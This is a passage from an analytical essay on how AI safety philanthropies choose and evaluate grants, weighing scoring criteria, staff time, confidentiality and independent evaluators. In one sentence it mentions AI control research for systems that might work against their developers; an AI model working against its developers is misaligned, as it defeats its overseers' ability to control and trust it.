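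Green-Lowe checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the five funders' AI safety grantmakers and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. A few had worked for ordinary charities, including one who had spent a decade in a senior fundraising job. He did not count the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, or people who worked on other causes, such as Carl Robichaud at Longview. Robichaud had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years, and Green-Lowe suggested that Longview's AI staff ask him for help.

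Green-Lowe's second argument was that he doubted the five funders' staff had learned much from their years of experience about which grants work. A funder of malaria programmes can see whether malaria falls in the places it funds, and gradually find out which grants succeed. A funder of AI policy work is trying to prevent a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, and by the time it knows which, it is too late to change its grants. It would have to choose earlier signs of success and make a special effort to measure them, and Green-Lowe found no evidence that any of the five had done this.

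He wanted funders to score applications against written criteria. He had previously helped run yearly funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Under his proposal for AI safety, grantmakers could still overrule the total if they explained why. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend about half a percent of its AI governance grants on this, or at least $600,000 a year.

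### How the funders replied

Green-Lowe recorded several replies. One grantmaker warned that groups would game any measure. If a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, for example, advocates could fill their calendars with pointless ones. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund had no common criteria because it deliberately had managers with different principles. The manager also doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. Another manager at the fund had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms" averted per dollar, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but later concluded that such estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement.

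Oliver Habryka replied publicly that few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, though many would do it for about ten hours a week. Part-time staff take almost as long to vet as full-time staff but do a fraction of the work. As of December 2026, none of the five funders appears to have published a full response.

Gaming is a serious concern. In the Gates teaching programme, generous ratings couldn't hide the missed goals because the evaluators also had test scores, which principals controlled much less. This suggests that funders worried about gaming could include some measures that grantees can't easily influence, rather than give up measuring.

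Some of the measures Green-Lowe proposed would fail that test. His suggestions included counting meetings with politicians, press coverage and edits to bills. An advocacy group can easily arrange more meetings. Hewlett's nuclear grants met most of their targets even though the treaties they were supposed to produce stalled. Edits to bills are a better measure, because someone outside the group has to accept them.

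A fund whose managers have different principles has a reason not to impose one scoring system on them, but it also has a good opportunity to find out whose judgement is best. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund already scored applications from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. A reviewer could take a random 100 of its 820 or so grants and check whether higher-scoring grants did better. If about half of the sample had succeeded, the reviewer would know the fund's true success rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. Differences between managers would be harder to see because the scores of approved grants fall in a narrow range, but the study could still report them without naming any grantees.

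Green-Lowe's argument about credentials is much weaker than his argument about learning. He probably overrates experience at traditional foundations. In the 2015 survey of evaluation staff, few thought their own foundation accurately understood what it had achieved for the people it wanted to help. Scoring applications is also easier for rehousing programmes, which all provide the same countable thing, than for AI research, and it doesn't tell a funder what its past grants achieved.

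The census is also going out of date. Loïc Watine, who has directed EA Funds since January 2026, came from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation known for testing anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials (EA Funds).

### Do results come too late to be useful?

We found no public statement in which an AI safety funder explains why it doesn't commission outside evaluations. Some of the reasons below come from what funders have said about hiring, speed and secrecy, and others are objections a funder could reasonably raise.

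The first is that nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. MacArthur's evaluators had the same problem with nuclear weapons, so they checked the earlier steps toward reducing the risk. Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues also argue in *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* that funders can measure attempts to build a field, and cite the Heising-Simons Foundation among those that have.

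In its recruitment post, Coefficient Giving cites as a strength that its staff have spent more than a decade watching what impact their grants "did or didn't have". If the staff have learned from results, some results must arrive early enough to be useful, and an outsider could check whether the staff drew the right lessons.

A better objection is that AI changes too fast for evaluations to keep up. RAND's final report on teaching came out eight months after the Gates Foundation had announced its change of direction. In AI, a late evaluation can do harm. If Coefficient Giving had waited three years for an evaluation to confirm its disappointment with its early technical safety grants, it might have been even slower to increase its spending on such research.

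But this is an argument for shorter reviews, like the quarterly checks on work plans in MacArthur's Big Bets. Coefficient Giving could have an outsider spend six weeks reviewing each of its largest grants shortly before staff decide whether to renew it. For example, it recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

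For such a review to work, staff would have to record their expectations when they make the grant. A funder of safety research might predict a 40 percent chance that at least two leading AI companies will be using one of the grantee's methods by the end of 2027. It might also name events that would trigger an earlier review, such as the companies solving the same problem themselves, or AI models becoming able to do most of the grantee's research. Reviewers should be as free to recommend more money as less, since most of the mistakes Coefficient Giving has admitted in its AI work involved doing too little.

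This would show whether a method had reached anyone who could use it, which citations and published papers don't. But a company might adopt a method that doesn't work, so adoption wouldn't show whether the research had made a catastrophe less likely.

### Is an evaluation worth the staff time?

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Evaluations take staff time that could go to making grants, and this is probably the strongest practical reason for doing few of them.

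If an evaluation takes two weeks of a grantmaker's fifty-week year, it would delay between $1.2 million and $4 million of grants. If money does a fifth less good when it arrives a year late, the delay costs the equivalent of $240,000 to $800,000. Adding $137,000 for the evaluator, Hewlett's median contract in 2016, brings the evaluation's total cost to between about $380,000 and $940,000.

That is far too much to spend evaluating a $43,000 grant, the Long-Term Future Fund's average. But an evaluation done before renewing a $70 million grant would pay for itself if it made the new grant about 0.5 to 1.3 percent more valuable. Many evaluations change nothing, though. Hewlett's evaluations informed decisions about a strategy only 38 percent of the time in the later years it studied. If the same were true here, the evaluations that did inform decisions would have to make the new grant up to 3.5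 percent more valuable, which still seems achievable.

Funders should evaluate a few very large grants and strategies and do cheap checks on a random sample of the small ones. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, so a handful of evaluations could cover a large share of its money.

Coefficient Giving also has enough people to manage them. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that about 70 of the funder's staff work on AI safety. The typical foundation in the 2019 survey had one evaluation employee for almost 16 programme staff, and at that ratio Coefficient Giving would have about four. Four people could manage many short reviews without taking much of the grantmakers' time.

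Evaluations might even ease the shortage of grantmakers. Funders are slow to hire grantmakers and give them independence, partly because a bad decision can have serious consequences and a busy manager can't quickly check someone's judgement. A record of how each person's past grants turned out would make their judgement easier to check, although it would take a few years to build up.

### Does honesty hurt grantees, or reveal secrets?

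By the *Bulletin*'s rough figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of the money that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. If it publicly called a grantee's work poor, the grantee might struggle to find another funder. Removing the grantee's name wouldn't help much in such a small field. A published verdict could be a lasting embarrassment for a young researcher with one small grant, which is why Sempere kept most of his assessments private.

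This is a good reason not to publish verdicts on individuals, but a weaker one for a funder to say nothing about its own decisions. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation discussed its own at length. Coefficient Giving could explain why its early technical safety grants disappointed its staff by describing what they had expected from a group of twenty grants, how many had produced research that others built on, and what the staff would now do differently. It could show the grantees the draft first and wait to publish until they had secured their next funding.

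Funders also hurt grantees when they don't explain their decisions. In its rejection letter to Green-Lowe, Open Philanthropy praised his organisation's policy ideas and doubted its political skill, without explaining how it had judged either. Longview gave no specific criticism in its letter. An applicant can't fix a weakness that nobody has described, and other donors may assume that a rejection means something worse than it does. Funders can't write detailed letters to hundreds of applicants, but they could write them to the few large organisations they come close to funding.

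Some information has to stay secret, because grants may concern ways to steal an AI model or private talks with a government. Longview sends some of its fund reports only to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects. EA Funds' new fund will decide with each grantee whether a grant needs to be private. Both arrangements are reasonable, but in both the funder is still reporting on itself.

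A confidential evaluation with a public summary would address most of this. The evaluator could see everything, the funder and its main donors could read the full report, and everyone else would get a few pages on the strategy's goals, whether it was on track to meet them and what the funder would change. The summary is the weak point: Hewlett published only part of the evaluation of its donor strategy, and critics could reasonably wonder what was in the rest.

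It would help if the evaluator wrote the summary and stated how much of the money it covered. It would also help if someone outside the foundation settled disputes about what to remove. Honig and colleagues found that aid agencies' disclosure policies improved projects only where outsiders could appeal to an independent body. Foundations differ from aid agencies, but staff at both are tempted to call awkward information sensitive.

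New donors have the most to gain from this. Coefficient Giving tells them that it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones its main donor funds, and it cites past successes as evidence. Those donors may be about to give billions of dollars, and they can't learn from successes alone how often the same approach failed. They could ask to read confidential evaluations as a condition of giving.

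Funders could also share more with each other. In the comments on the recruitment post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker mentioned having specific information that counted against some of the groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. Another commenter suggested passing such information on, which a grantmaker could do by phone without embarrassing anyone in public.

### Who could carry out the evaluations?

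80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that the field has no well-developed supply of trained grantmakers, and that candidates usually need knowledge of AI safety and professional experience. An evaluator of technical research would need much the same. Most people with that knowledge work for organisations that Coefficient Giving funds, or might want to. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that it could be difficult to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, and an evaluator from the same circle would have the same difficulty.

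An AI safety funder could pair evaluators with specialists, as Hewlett did for its cybersecurity grants. The evaluation firm would run the interviews and write the conclusions, and two or three researchers would judge the technical work. The researchers would disclose who funds them and stay out of decisions about their own employers and close collaborators. A different donor could pay the researchers, so that they wouldn't be criticising the funder paying them.

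If Habryka is right that many capable people would happily spend ten hours a week on grants but don't want a career in grantmaking, a short evaluation might suit them well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already recruits people for a month or two at a time to recommend grants. It could pay some of them to spend the same amount of time finding out what happened to grants made three years earlier.

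Whoever evaluates a grant will need records from the time it was made. Giving What We Can struggled to get information about Longview's fund, and Hewlett's evaluators had a similar problem with its small grants for strengthening organisations. A funder that isn't ready to hire evaluators can still have each grantmaker spend an hour writing down what a large grant should achieve, by when, and how likely that is. It can also ask grantees at the start to agree to a later review.
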